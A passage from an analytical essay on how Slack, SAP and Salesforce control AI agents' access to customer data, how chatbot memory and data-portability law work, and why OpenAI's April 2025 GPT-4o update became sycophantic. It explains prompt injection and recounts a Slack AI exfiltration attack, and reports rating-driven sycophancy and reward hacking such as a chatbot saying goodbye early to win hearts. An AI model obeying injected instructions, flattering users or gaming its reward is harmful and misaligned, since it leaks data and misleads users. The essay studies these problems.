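On the same day, Slack announced much lower rate limits for commercial apps that it had not approved for its add-on store, the Marketplace. These apps can request a channel's message history once a minute and receive at most 15 messages per request. At that limit of 21,600 messages a day, copying an archive of ten million messages would take 463 days. It would have taken less than four hours at the earlier rate of about 50 requests a minute and up to 1,000 messages per request. A company whose 1,000 employees each write 30 messages a day produces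 30,000 messages daily, more than the app could copy.

Salesforce justified the change by saying that AI raises serious questions about how companies handle customer data. Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their ability to use their own data with their chosen AI platform. Both statements are true, though each serves the interests of the company that made it. An outside index is a second copy of a company's private conversations, which someone could steal, but the customer had asked for that copy and Slack overruled the decision.

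Slack doesn't let Glean store customers' messages, but it keeps a full index of every customer's messages for its own search, and its AI features use that index to answer questions. Its privacy principles also let it learn across users by training the models that rank search results and recommend channels on customers' data, unless a customer opts out. Slack says it won't train generative models on that data without consent.

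### SAP's policy of April 2026

Companies have connected other software to SAP for decades. In an ordinary integration, a programmer decides in advance which calls the software will make. A web shop, for example, checks the stock, creates an order and requests an invoice, always in the same sequence. With an agent, the model picks each call after seeing the result of the last one. If someone asks it why a delivery is late, it may look up the order, then the supplier, then forty other orders from that supplier.

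SAP's policy restricts the second kind of use, in which an AI system plans and carries out its own sequence of calls. In a customer presentation, SAP (2026) says that it published the policy on 27 April and that autonomous agents may connect "only via an endorsed SAP architecture". The restriction also covers large-scale data extraction. Integrations that use SAP's published APIs for their documented purpose can continue.

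The approved routes use two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent discover and call a program's functions. SAP's MCP gateway turns APIs into such functions, and an outside agent has to register to get credentials for them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an outside agent hand a task to another agent, such as one built on SAP's assistant Joule, which does the work inside SAP and returns the result.

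Under A2A, SAP's agent learns which steps worked, while the outside vendor sees only the result. Under MCP, the outside agent chooses the steps, but the gateway logs its calls. SAP presents these logs as a tool for audits and troubleshooting. If its contracts allow it, SAP could also use them to see which tasks customers give to rival agents and decide what to build next.

*企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on 9 June SAP began blocking non-compliant calls and workarounds such as proxy servers and custom code. SAP describes a narrower restriction, in which the June patch stops other companies' tools from using one interface, ODP-RFC, to copy data out of SAP in bulk. SAP says this is the only interface it has prohibited so far, and customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. For everything else, SAP promises to talk to a customer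 before restricting anything and says there are "no automatic blocks". SAP's account is the better evidence of what its patch does, but SAP could still restrict access after talking to a customer.

Critics have called the policy an "agent tax" because, according to 虎嗅网, SAP now charges for each call through its gateway. SAP says in its presentation that customers can use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed route, evidently in response to customers' worries that the policy would force them to use Joule. SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, repeated the point in October, promising "full interoperability" through the agent gateway (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). An open protocol lets any vendor connect in the same way, but it doesn't limit what SAP may charge or which functions it offers.

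The timing of SAP's policy also made people suspicious. Two months earlier, in February 2026, the German-speaking SAP user group DSAG had published a survey in which only 3% of customers used SAP's own AI in live operations. Among companies that were running AI, 77% used other vendors' tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot. SAP disputed the sample size. The results show that SAP had a competitive reason to act and had gathered little feedback on its own AI. They don't prove that this was its motive, because agent traffic was growing at the same time.

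### Salesforce opens its data, then charges for it

Salesforce seemed to take the opposite approach with its customer records. It built an MCP server that, according to Salesforce, lets agents running in Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor discover and use Salesforce functions without a programmer specifying each one. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic that put 37 ready-made sales skills inside Claude, so a salesperson can update records without opening Salesforce.

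On the same day, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told investors that agents' use of the company's applications through MCP and typed commands had risen sixfold in the quarter to July. He did not give the starting level, which may have been very low. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports his argument that the leading models depend on customer-record software instead of replacing it.

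In October, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents as soon as November, as a step towards charging for them. By 3 December, Salesforce had a price model. According to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), Salesforce now distinguishes agents that belong to business users from more autonomous ones that belong to the enterprise. The autonomous agents will use "flex credits" when they call its MCP server.

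The distinction makes commercial sense because Salesforce has long charged for each employee who uses its software. A salesperson who works through Claude still needs a licence, but an autonomous agent that does the work of ten salespeople could make ten licences unnecessary.

In May 2025 Salesforce sold credits for its own agents at $500 per 100,000 and charged 20 credits, or ten cents, per action. If outside agents paid the same rate, a customer service agent that took ten actions to answer a question would cost its user a dollar in fees. Fin charges 99 cents for a whole resolution. A competitor such as Sierra or Decagon would find it hard to match that price for clients whose records are in Salesforce, while Fin, which Salesforce now owns, would in effect be paying its parent.

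### Why a fee can earn more than a ban

Suppose a software owner's agent does a task in a way that is worth $2 to the customer, an outside agent does it better, in a way that is worth $3, and each agent costs $1 to run. If the owner bans the outside agent, the owner can earn at most $1, by charging $2 for its own agent's work. If the owner admits the outside agent for a fee, the owner can earn up to $2, because the customer will pay up to $3 in total and the outside vendor needs only $1 to cover its costs.

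In practice the fee would be lower, because customers can do the task by hand or threaten to leave. But the software owner can earn more by charging a better rival than from its own agent. It doesn't need feedback, a good model or even its own assistant to collect the fee. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a fee of 50 cents per task handicaps the entrant as a closed API does, but less.

The example also suggests why both Slack and SAP are stricter about copies than about live access. A ban on copies protects an owner's future fees as well as its data. The owner can charge for every lookup, but a rival with a full copy needs the owner only for updates, and the customer could eventually use that copy to replace the original software.

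### How good the security argument is

One of SAP's two main reasons for its policy is stability. SAP says automated traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and arrives in bursts that older APIs were not built to handle. This is plausible, since an agent can retry a failing step hundreds of times. SAP supports the claim partly with a chart of bots that collect data in bursts for training and for grounding (looking up facts to support an answer). Those bots sound more like web scrapers than like an agent that a paying customer has authorised to check the customer's own orders.

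A rate limit would also deal with overload. An owner worried only about its servers could set the same limit for its own assistant and everyone else's. It wouldn't need to know whether a person or a model had planned the calls.

The other reason is security, and the danger is real. An agent reads text written by strangers, such as emails and support requests, and it can follow an instruction in that text as if it came from its user. This is called prompt injection. If the agent can also open private records and send information out, an attacker can use it to steal those records. In a purchasing system, the agent might be tricked into changing a supplier's bank details.

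Outside tools have also leaked data without any such trick. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat tool made by Salesloft, and used them to copy records from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Drift's customers had given it broad, long-lasting access, and the stolen tokens gave the attackers the same access. SAP's gateway provides scoped credentials, registration and logs, which would make an attack like this harder to carry out and easier to notice.

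A ban on stored copies would have done little to stop the theft, since the thieves took the records through the API with valid tokens. It does protect against a break-in at the company that would otherwise hold the index. It also keeps permissions current, because a live search reflects an employee's loss of access to a channel immediately, while an index may keep returning the channel's messages until its next update.

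But the software owner's own assistant can also leak data. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could post instructions in a public Slack channel and make Slack's AI reveal a secret from another user's private channel. The AI wrote a link with the secret hidden in the URL, and clicking the link would have sent the secret to the attacker. This worked without an outside API or a second copy of the messages. Slack fixed the problem.

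An outside agent is probably somewhat riskier than the software owner's own agent, because it usually connects to more apps and so has more ways to send data out. A gateway can limit what an outside agent reads, but it can't control what the agent does with the data afterwards. SAP's clients regularly ask whether a model could pass their data to places it shouldn't go, finance chief Dominik Asam said in October, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). They ask this about the models SAP itself offers, which number more than 70 in its agent-building tool.

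Security concerns justify narrow permissions, registration, logging and perhaps an outside audit of anyone who stores a copy of the data. They are a much weaker reason to forbid every vendor from storing copies, including one that passes the audit and that the customer trusts. They don't justify a fee above the cost of running the checks.

### What ownership is worth without an interface

Neither Slack nor SAP disputes that customers own their messages and records, but an agent also needs a working connection, which the software owner controls.

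Customers can get around some of the limits. Apps that a Slack customer writes for its own use keep the old, higher rate limits. SAP customers can still build their own interfaces, although SAP forbids using them to get around the policy. A large company with its own engineers can therefore do more than a small one that has to buy a finished product. Customers can also export their data, but an export is out of date within a day, and an agent can't create an order through it.

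### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives business customers rights that a vendor's contract can't take away. Individuals have a separate right to move their personal data, which matters more for chatbots. Two parts of the Act are relevant to AI agents.

One part covers connected products, such as factory machines and vehicles. The user of a machine can require whoever holds its data to share it with another company the user chooses. This helps with the factory assistant Abbott described. The largest platforms, which the EU designates as gatekeepers, can't receive data this way, so the rule favours smaller AI vendors.

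The other part covers cloud services, including software such as Slack and the cloud versions of SAP. A customer who wants to switch can be required to give at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a common machine-readable format, though it can hold back its own trade secrets. It may charge for switching until 12 January 2027, but no more than its costs, and can't charge after that date.

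These rules make it easier to leave a provider, but a company that wants to use Glean or Claude usually wants to keep Slack or SAP. Article 34 of the Act applies several of the same duties, including the duty to provide open interfaces, when a customer uses two cloud services in parallel. It also limits charges for moving data between them to the provider's cost.

If that limit applied to agents, a fee of ten cents per action would be hard to defend, because sending a few kilobytes costs a tiny fraction of a cent. An owner would reply that the fee pays for using its software's functions and security checks, and that moving data is only a small part of an agent's work. The law was written mainly for companies that move files between clouds, and it is unclear from the text whether an agent that makes thousands of small calls is doing the same thing. Glean has a stronger claim, because copying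 messages into an index is much closer to an ordinary data transfer.

The Act's cloud rules also leave out software that customers run on their own computers, including many older SAP installations. These customers have the most records in SAP, but the Act helps them less than it helps cloud customers.

### Agents that use the screen

An agent can also avoid the API by using the software's screen as a person does. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another to see what happened. The owner can't easily block this, because employees need the same screen.

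Screen use is a poor way to collect data in bulk. An API can return 500 invoices in one response. If the screen shows 25 at a time, the agent has to open and read 20 pages, with a call to the model at every step. For a task such as approving one invoice, the extra time may not matter. Screen use therefore weakens an owner's control over agents that carry out tasks much more than its control over companies that build indexes. It is also less secure than an API, because the agent works with all of the employee's permissions and the owner can't easily tell from its logs which of them took an action.

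The owner can still object under its contract or in court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, and complained that the agent hid that it was not a person. In 2017 the High Court in London ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP additional licence fees because salespeople and customers had used its SAP system through two apps built on Salesforce. SAP had claimed more than £54 million. The case was about people who used SAP indirectly, but a vendor could make a similar argument about an agent that logs in with one employee's account and does the work of many.

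### Customers who can leave

How much an owner can restrict or charge ultimately depends on how hard it is for customers to switch. Moving from Slack to Microsoft Teams is unpleasant, and old conversations lose some of their value, but people can send messages in the new service on the first day. Replacing SAP can take years, because a company's accounts, stock and payroll all run on it and have to keep running during the change. SAP can therefore impose more unpopular terms than Slack can before customers leave.

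SAP plans to end standard support for ECC, its older system, at the end of 2027, and more than 10,000 customers have not yet moved off it, according to 虎嗅网. Many of them will have to rebuild their systems anyway, so switching to a competitor would add less to the cost than it normally would. These customers can ask for agent access at a fixed price before they sign a new contract, because they will have much less to bargain with once they have moved to SAP's newer system.

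## ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude: personal memory and the cost of switching

Replacing SAP can take years, but a person can start using a different chatbot in under a minute, often for free. They do leave behind whatever the old one has stored about them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have spent the past two years expanding this personal memory, and Anthropic and Google have also built tools for importing it from competitors.

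### How an assistant remembers a person

A chatbot's memory is text about the user that software saves and adds to the prompt in later conversations. There are four main ways to produce it.

The simplest form of personal memory is a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Such a list is easy to check, but it can become outdated. In August, ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore to someone who is back home in California.

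In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many past chats and writes a summary of the user. The summary can include things the user never asked ChatGPT to remember, and the process can later change "is going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore". Running the process for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for free users to about a fifth before it could start offering those users the 2026 version.

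A summary leaves out most details, so an assistant may also search old chats, much as Glean searches a company's messages. This works well for "what did we decide about the logo?" because the question contains the search term. It works less well when a user asks for a dinner recipe and mentioned being vegetarian a year ago, because the software has to infer from a request that doesn't mention her diet that it should look it up.

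The fourth source is accounts that she connects, such as her email. These can hold more text than a model can read at once, which Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls the "context packing problem". Someone who gets 30 emails a day has about 110,000 after ten years. At 200 words each, that is 22 million words. A model that can read 750,000 words at once could take in only about 3% of them, so the software has to choose that 3% beforehand.

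ChatGPT uses all four methods. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It may list the sources it used below a reply, though the list can be incomplete.

Claude now saves separate topics during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. Users can read and edit each topic, and paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user might want to let Claude save.

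Google began giving free Gemini users memory of past chats in February 2026, except in Europe, according to 9to5Google (2026). In November it added a summary that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships, and lets users correct it. Google officially limits the summary to American subscribers, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the US.

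### What Google has before the first chat

Within-user learning normally gives a vendor no advantage with new customers, but Google is an exception. It may already hold fifteen years of a person's email, photos and searches before they first use Gemini.

In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use that archive. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his tyre size or licence plate. Gemini found the plate in a photo, identified his van's exact model from his email, and suggested all-weather tyres because his photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma. Woodward calls it "a key differentiator" that this data is already at Google, so people don't have to send it elsewhere.

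These records contain facts that people wouldn't think to tell a chatbot, but not the context needed to interpret them. Woodward's example is a man with hundreds of photos of himself on a golf course. Gemini may conclude that he loves golf, when he actually goes because his son plays. Memory from conversations contains fewer facts, but people usually mention them for a reason that the assistant can see.

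People can connect Gmail to ChatGPT and Claude too, so Google doesn't have exclusive use of the archive. Photos are harder to reach, because since March 2025 Google has let outside apps read only the pictures they uploaded or that the user selects. A rival can't search a whole library for a licence plate, for example. Google also decides what other companies may do through the Gmail API. Much of its lead in personal memory therefore comes from controlling access to data, as Slack and SAP also do.

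The feature is off by default. To use it in March 2026, people had to let Google save their Gemini activity. To get answers personalised with their photos, they also had to turn on face grouping and tell Google which face was theirs.

### Whether memory improves the answers

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts about users, follows their preferences, and accounts for the passage of time. From the 2025 version to the 2026 one, the recall score rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, the preference score from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the time score from 52.2% to 75.1%. The 2026 version still fails about one in six recall questions and a quarter of those about time.

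The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose prompts for which the right answer depends on memory, so the scores provide little evidence of how often memory matters in ordinary use. They also don't count the opposite mistake of bringing up something irrelevant, which Woodward calls "over-personalization" and admits that Gemini does.

Memory can also make answers worse in a way that users may like. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The models tended to agree too readily when they had the conversations. A memory profile had the largest effect, raising excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small and the models are now old. But if people enjoy being agreed with, higher satisfaction with a personalised assistant would not prove that its answers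 had improved.

### What moves to a rival

Suppose Ana has used ChatGPT for three years and wants to move to Claude. She copies a prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and uses it to ask ChatGPT for every stored memory, including her instructions, personal details, projects and corrections, in her own words where possible. She then pastes ChatGPT's answer into Claude, which divides it into separate memories. Gemini has a similar tool and, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, also lets her upload a file of chats downloaded from ChatGPT.

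| What ChatGPT has on Ana | If she moves to Claude | If she moves to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Her job, her clients and her rule against exclamation marks | Moves in the written profile | Moves in the written profile |
| Her daughter's hobbies | May be lost, because Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work | Moves if ChatGPT lists them |
| Her gluten allergy | Claude won't save it unless she allows sensitive topics | Moves if ChatGPT lists it |
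| 1,500 old chats | Stay behind | Move as a file of up to 5 GB |
| Access to her Gmail | She has to connect it again | She has to turn it on in Gemini |
| Her reactions to past answers | Stay behind, apart from corrections that ChatGPT lists | Stay behind, apart from those in the profile or the chats |

The imported profile depends on how accurately ChatGPT lists what it has stored about the user. Anthropic has users prompt ChatGPT to confirm that the list is complete, but its answer can be wrong. ChatGPT can also draw on years of chats that aren't in list form. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not take in everything.

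Even a perfect profile of a ChatGPT user wouldn't make Claude behave like ChatGPT. If the profile records that the user likes short replies, one model may write two sentences and the other two paragraphs. The user has also learned how to phrase requests for ChatGPT, and a profile can't transfer that skill.

She can recover some of what stays behind. All Things How recommends that heavy users download their full ChatGPT history and have Claude's desktop app go through it. That takes more work than pasting a profile, but it gives Claude access to conversations that the official import leaves out.

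OpenAI would find it hard to stop any of this. Closing an API, as Slack can, wouldn't prevent Ana from copying a description of herself from her own screen. The import works because any model can read ordinary text, including text written by another company's model.

### Whether memory keeps people

There is little evidence on switching. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that OpenAI disrupted the old list of saved facts by moving to summaries, and calls that list a big reason for staying with ChatGPT instead of moving to Claude. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some people value the control a list gives them more than how much the assistant remembers.

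Stored memories did not stop other people from trying Claude. Early in 2026, during a campaign called QuitGPT, Claude became the top free iPhone app, according to *Ditching ChatGPT for Claude AI just got much easier*. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one reason for switching. Downloading the app is free, though, and many of these people may have kept using ChatGPT as well.

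Anthropic's import tool alone doesn't support the conclusion in the newsletter Engineer's Codex that "there's still no moat". Most people never changed search engines, even though they could always do so in seconds.

By a rough estimate, restating saved facts would take little time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, or about 26 per user. If Ana needed 20 seconds to restate each one, she could replace the whole list in under nine minutes. Facts that matter every day would come up in her first week anyway, and a fact she needs once a year would take one extra sentence each time.

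This leaves out the old chats and anything useful the assistant inferred without telling her. She may also expect to lose much more than nine minutes, and she will decide whether to leave based on what she expects. Google's users similarly stayed partly because they underrated Bing.

Researchers could adapt the Bing experiment to find out. They could pay ChatGPT users to try another assistant for two weeks, import the memories of a randomly chosen half, and compare how many in each half stay with the new assistant. The difference would show how much the prospect of losing importable memories keeps people from switching. It would not measure the obstacles to switching that an import can't remove.

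### The right to take data along

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to data portability. They can get the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, machine-readable format, and they can have the company send it directly to a competitor where this is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

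In guidelines from 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted the data a user has "provided" to include what the user enters and what a service observes about their use of it, such as a search history, but not what the company infers. If Ana typed that she is vegetarian, that fact is portable, and so are the chats themselves, but a conclusion ChatGPT drew from her questions, such as that she worries about money, is not.

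She can still get that conclusion under Article 15, which gives people a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences, but doesn't require the company to send it to a competitor. That limit matters when someone switches banks or music services, because the new company can't easily load a loose description of a customer into its systems. But a chatbot can read any text she pastes in, so the right of access is nearly as useful to her as portability.

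The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. Under Article 6(9), they must give users, and any company a user authorises, free and continuous access to data that the user provided or generated by using the service. A new assistant could then stay up to date while Ana keeps using the old service, whereas an export would only give it a copy of her data from the day she left.

However, this duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. The law lists virtual assistants as a type of service that can qualify, but the Commission designated none in 2023 or 2024. Google Search and YouTube are designated, so people in the EU can authorise a rival to receive their history from both. Gmail isn't, because in 2023 the Commission accepted Google's argument that it was not an important gateway for businesses. Google Photos isn't designated either, so the duty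 doesn't cover the email and photos that helped Woodward at the tyre shop.

Europeans also had fewer import tools. As of April 2026, Google didn't offer Gemini's import tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The GDPR requires companies to let users export their data, but it doesn't require competitors to build tools for importing it.

### Advertising from memories

A company can make money from an assistant's memory by using it to choose ads, even if the memory keeps nobody from leaving. Google used to promise in *Ads that respect your privacy* that it didn't use data from Drive, Gmail and Photos to choose ads. On 16 October 2026 it added an exception to its privacy policy, so the promise no longer covers people who let Google's ad-supported services use this data. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old and new wording.

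In Google's example, someone asks Search about a hotel she has booked, and Search uses the booking email to suggest things to do nearby. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains how this can lead to ads. Google says that ads won't draw directly on a person's inbox or photo library. But Search may make summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, which Google may use for ads, and the summary of a short email may be the whole email.

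Advertisers don't see any of this, and Google says it doesn't personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion. Ghedin thinks anything people share with Gemini can now be used for ads too. The new policy, as anoni.net describes it, mentions this use only for Search, so it is less clear whether the same applies to the Gemini app.

People can disconnect their accounts, but Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that information already saved in their search history may remain. Mehrotra (2026) notes in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* that opting out also limits Personal Intelligence. Google is therefore putting its best advantage over ChatGPT at some risk, because people who dislike the ads have a reason to turn off the feature that sets Gemini apart.

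Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalise ads in most countries. OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the US in February 2026. OpenAI matched the ads to the current conversation and, for users who allowed it, to past chats, and promised not to show chats to advertisers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of ads. That promise is easier for Anthropic to make because it earns most of its money from businesses.

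### What people know and what they can delete

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories studied without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights, such as what motivates a person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now all let at least some users read a summary or list of what the assistant remembers. But OpenAI warns that its summary may leave things out, so a user whose summary doesn't mention an illness can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it.

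Deleting a fact from ChatGPT is complicated because the software copies it into several places. Suppose Ana mentions a diagnosis in a chat. ChatGPT may save it as a memory, include it in her summary and repeat it in later conversations. The clinic's email may also be in her connected Gmail. To remove the diagnosis, she has to delete the saved memory, every chat that mentions it and any file that contains it, and disconnect Gmail. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the diagnosis but deletes none of these copies. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

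To make Gemini forget a fact, users likewise have to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that contains it, because Gemini can get the fact again from either one. Deleting a conversation with Claude used to delete what Claude had learned from it, but in the new version of Claude's memory, users have to delete those memories separately. When people use Claude through their employer, administrators can export their memories and even their incognito chats, which don't appear in the users' own history.

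### When a court wants the chats

A court order can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep those of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data.

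OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

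The search logs AOL released in 2006 showed that removing names does little to protect people if the text itself identifies them. Memory increases this risk, because a personalised reply repeats facts that the user gave months earlier. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asks only for takeaway food that is still open, and ChatGPT's answer names the user's neighbourhood. Most of the conversations in the publishers' sample took place before ChatGPT had any memory, and all of them took place before it could draw on a person's whole chat history. A similar sample from 2026 would reveal much more about each user.

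## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: feedback that made a model worse

Memory can make a chatbot agree too readily with one person, and training on ratings can make it do so with every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update a few days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and supported what they believed or wanted to do, even when they were wrong. OpenAI had just begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI had more ratings to learn from than almost any rival.

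### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which may reflect whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

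A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward, but 0.3 points higher on the reward for ratings. If ratings get a weight of w and the main reward gets 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2.

The honest answer scores 0.075 higher when w is 0.25, but the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher when w is 0.5. Two changes that each move a quarter of the weight towards pleasing the user would therefore pass if tested separately but fail if combined. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

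Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

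The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good user ratings, and the test partly measured whether it did. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

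### Which causes are certain

OpenAI was more definite in its first account than in its second. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI stated as fact that the update added a reward based on users' ratings and that no launch test tracked sycophancy. But it only "believed" that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and thought that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

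Neither account compares the released model with one trained without the new reward, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed to the fault. Research on other models gives better evidence that ratings can cause it.

### Why a flattering answer scores well

People rate an answer when they read it, usually before they know whether it was good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions. People who got the approving version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

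The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from people disliking the disapproving one. But participants often called the flattering version "objective" or "honest", which suggests that they hadn't noticed the flattery and so couldn't mark it down.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. Suppose a user states something false and the model can either agree or correct her. If every agreeing answer earns Δ more reward than every correcting one, training changes the odds of agreement to

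new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Take a model that agrees 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and let Δ be 1. With β at 1, it will agree about 40% of the time, and with β at 2, about 65%. A model that starts out agreeing only once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time at the stronger setting. Ratings therefore do most harm where the model was already unsure.

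The researchers then measured how often real rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded objection. For each question, they used publicly available reward models, which predict human preferences, to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others. The same training pressure can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on whether the reward favours agreement or correction.

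Shapira and his co-authors suspect that the lean is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because she may share the mistake. They haven't tested this. If they are right, ratings from a product's users are riskier than ratings from paid strangers, because users rate answers to their own questions.

### Who gives the ratings

The people who rate answers are a small and unusual group. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Hearts are most common when people treat the chatbot as a companion, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing. People also often use them to end a conversation warmly.

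Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared two versions of the chatbot with one that ignored hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
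| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, like the cases Cursor found in Composer. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The 28% gain looks much smaller in absolute terms, since hearts rose from 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Meta would have changed the chatbot for everyone to get that increase. Meanwhile, the helpfulness score, produced by a model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%.

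Anthropic has found a related pattern in ratings of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed Claude moral judgments or personal decisions that were theirs to make. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

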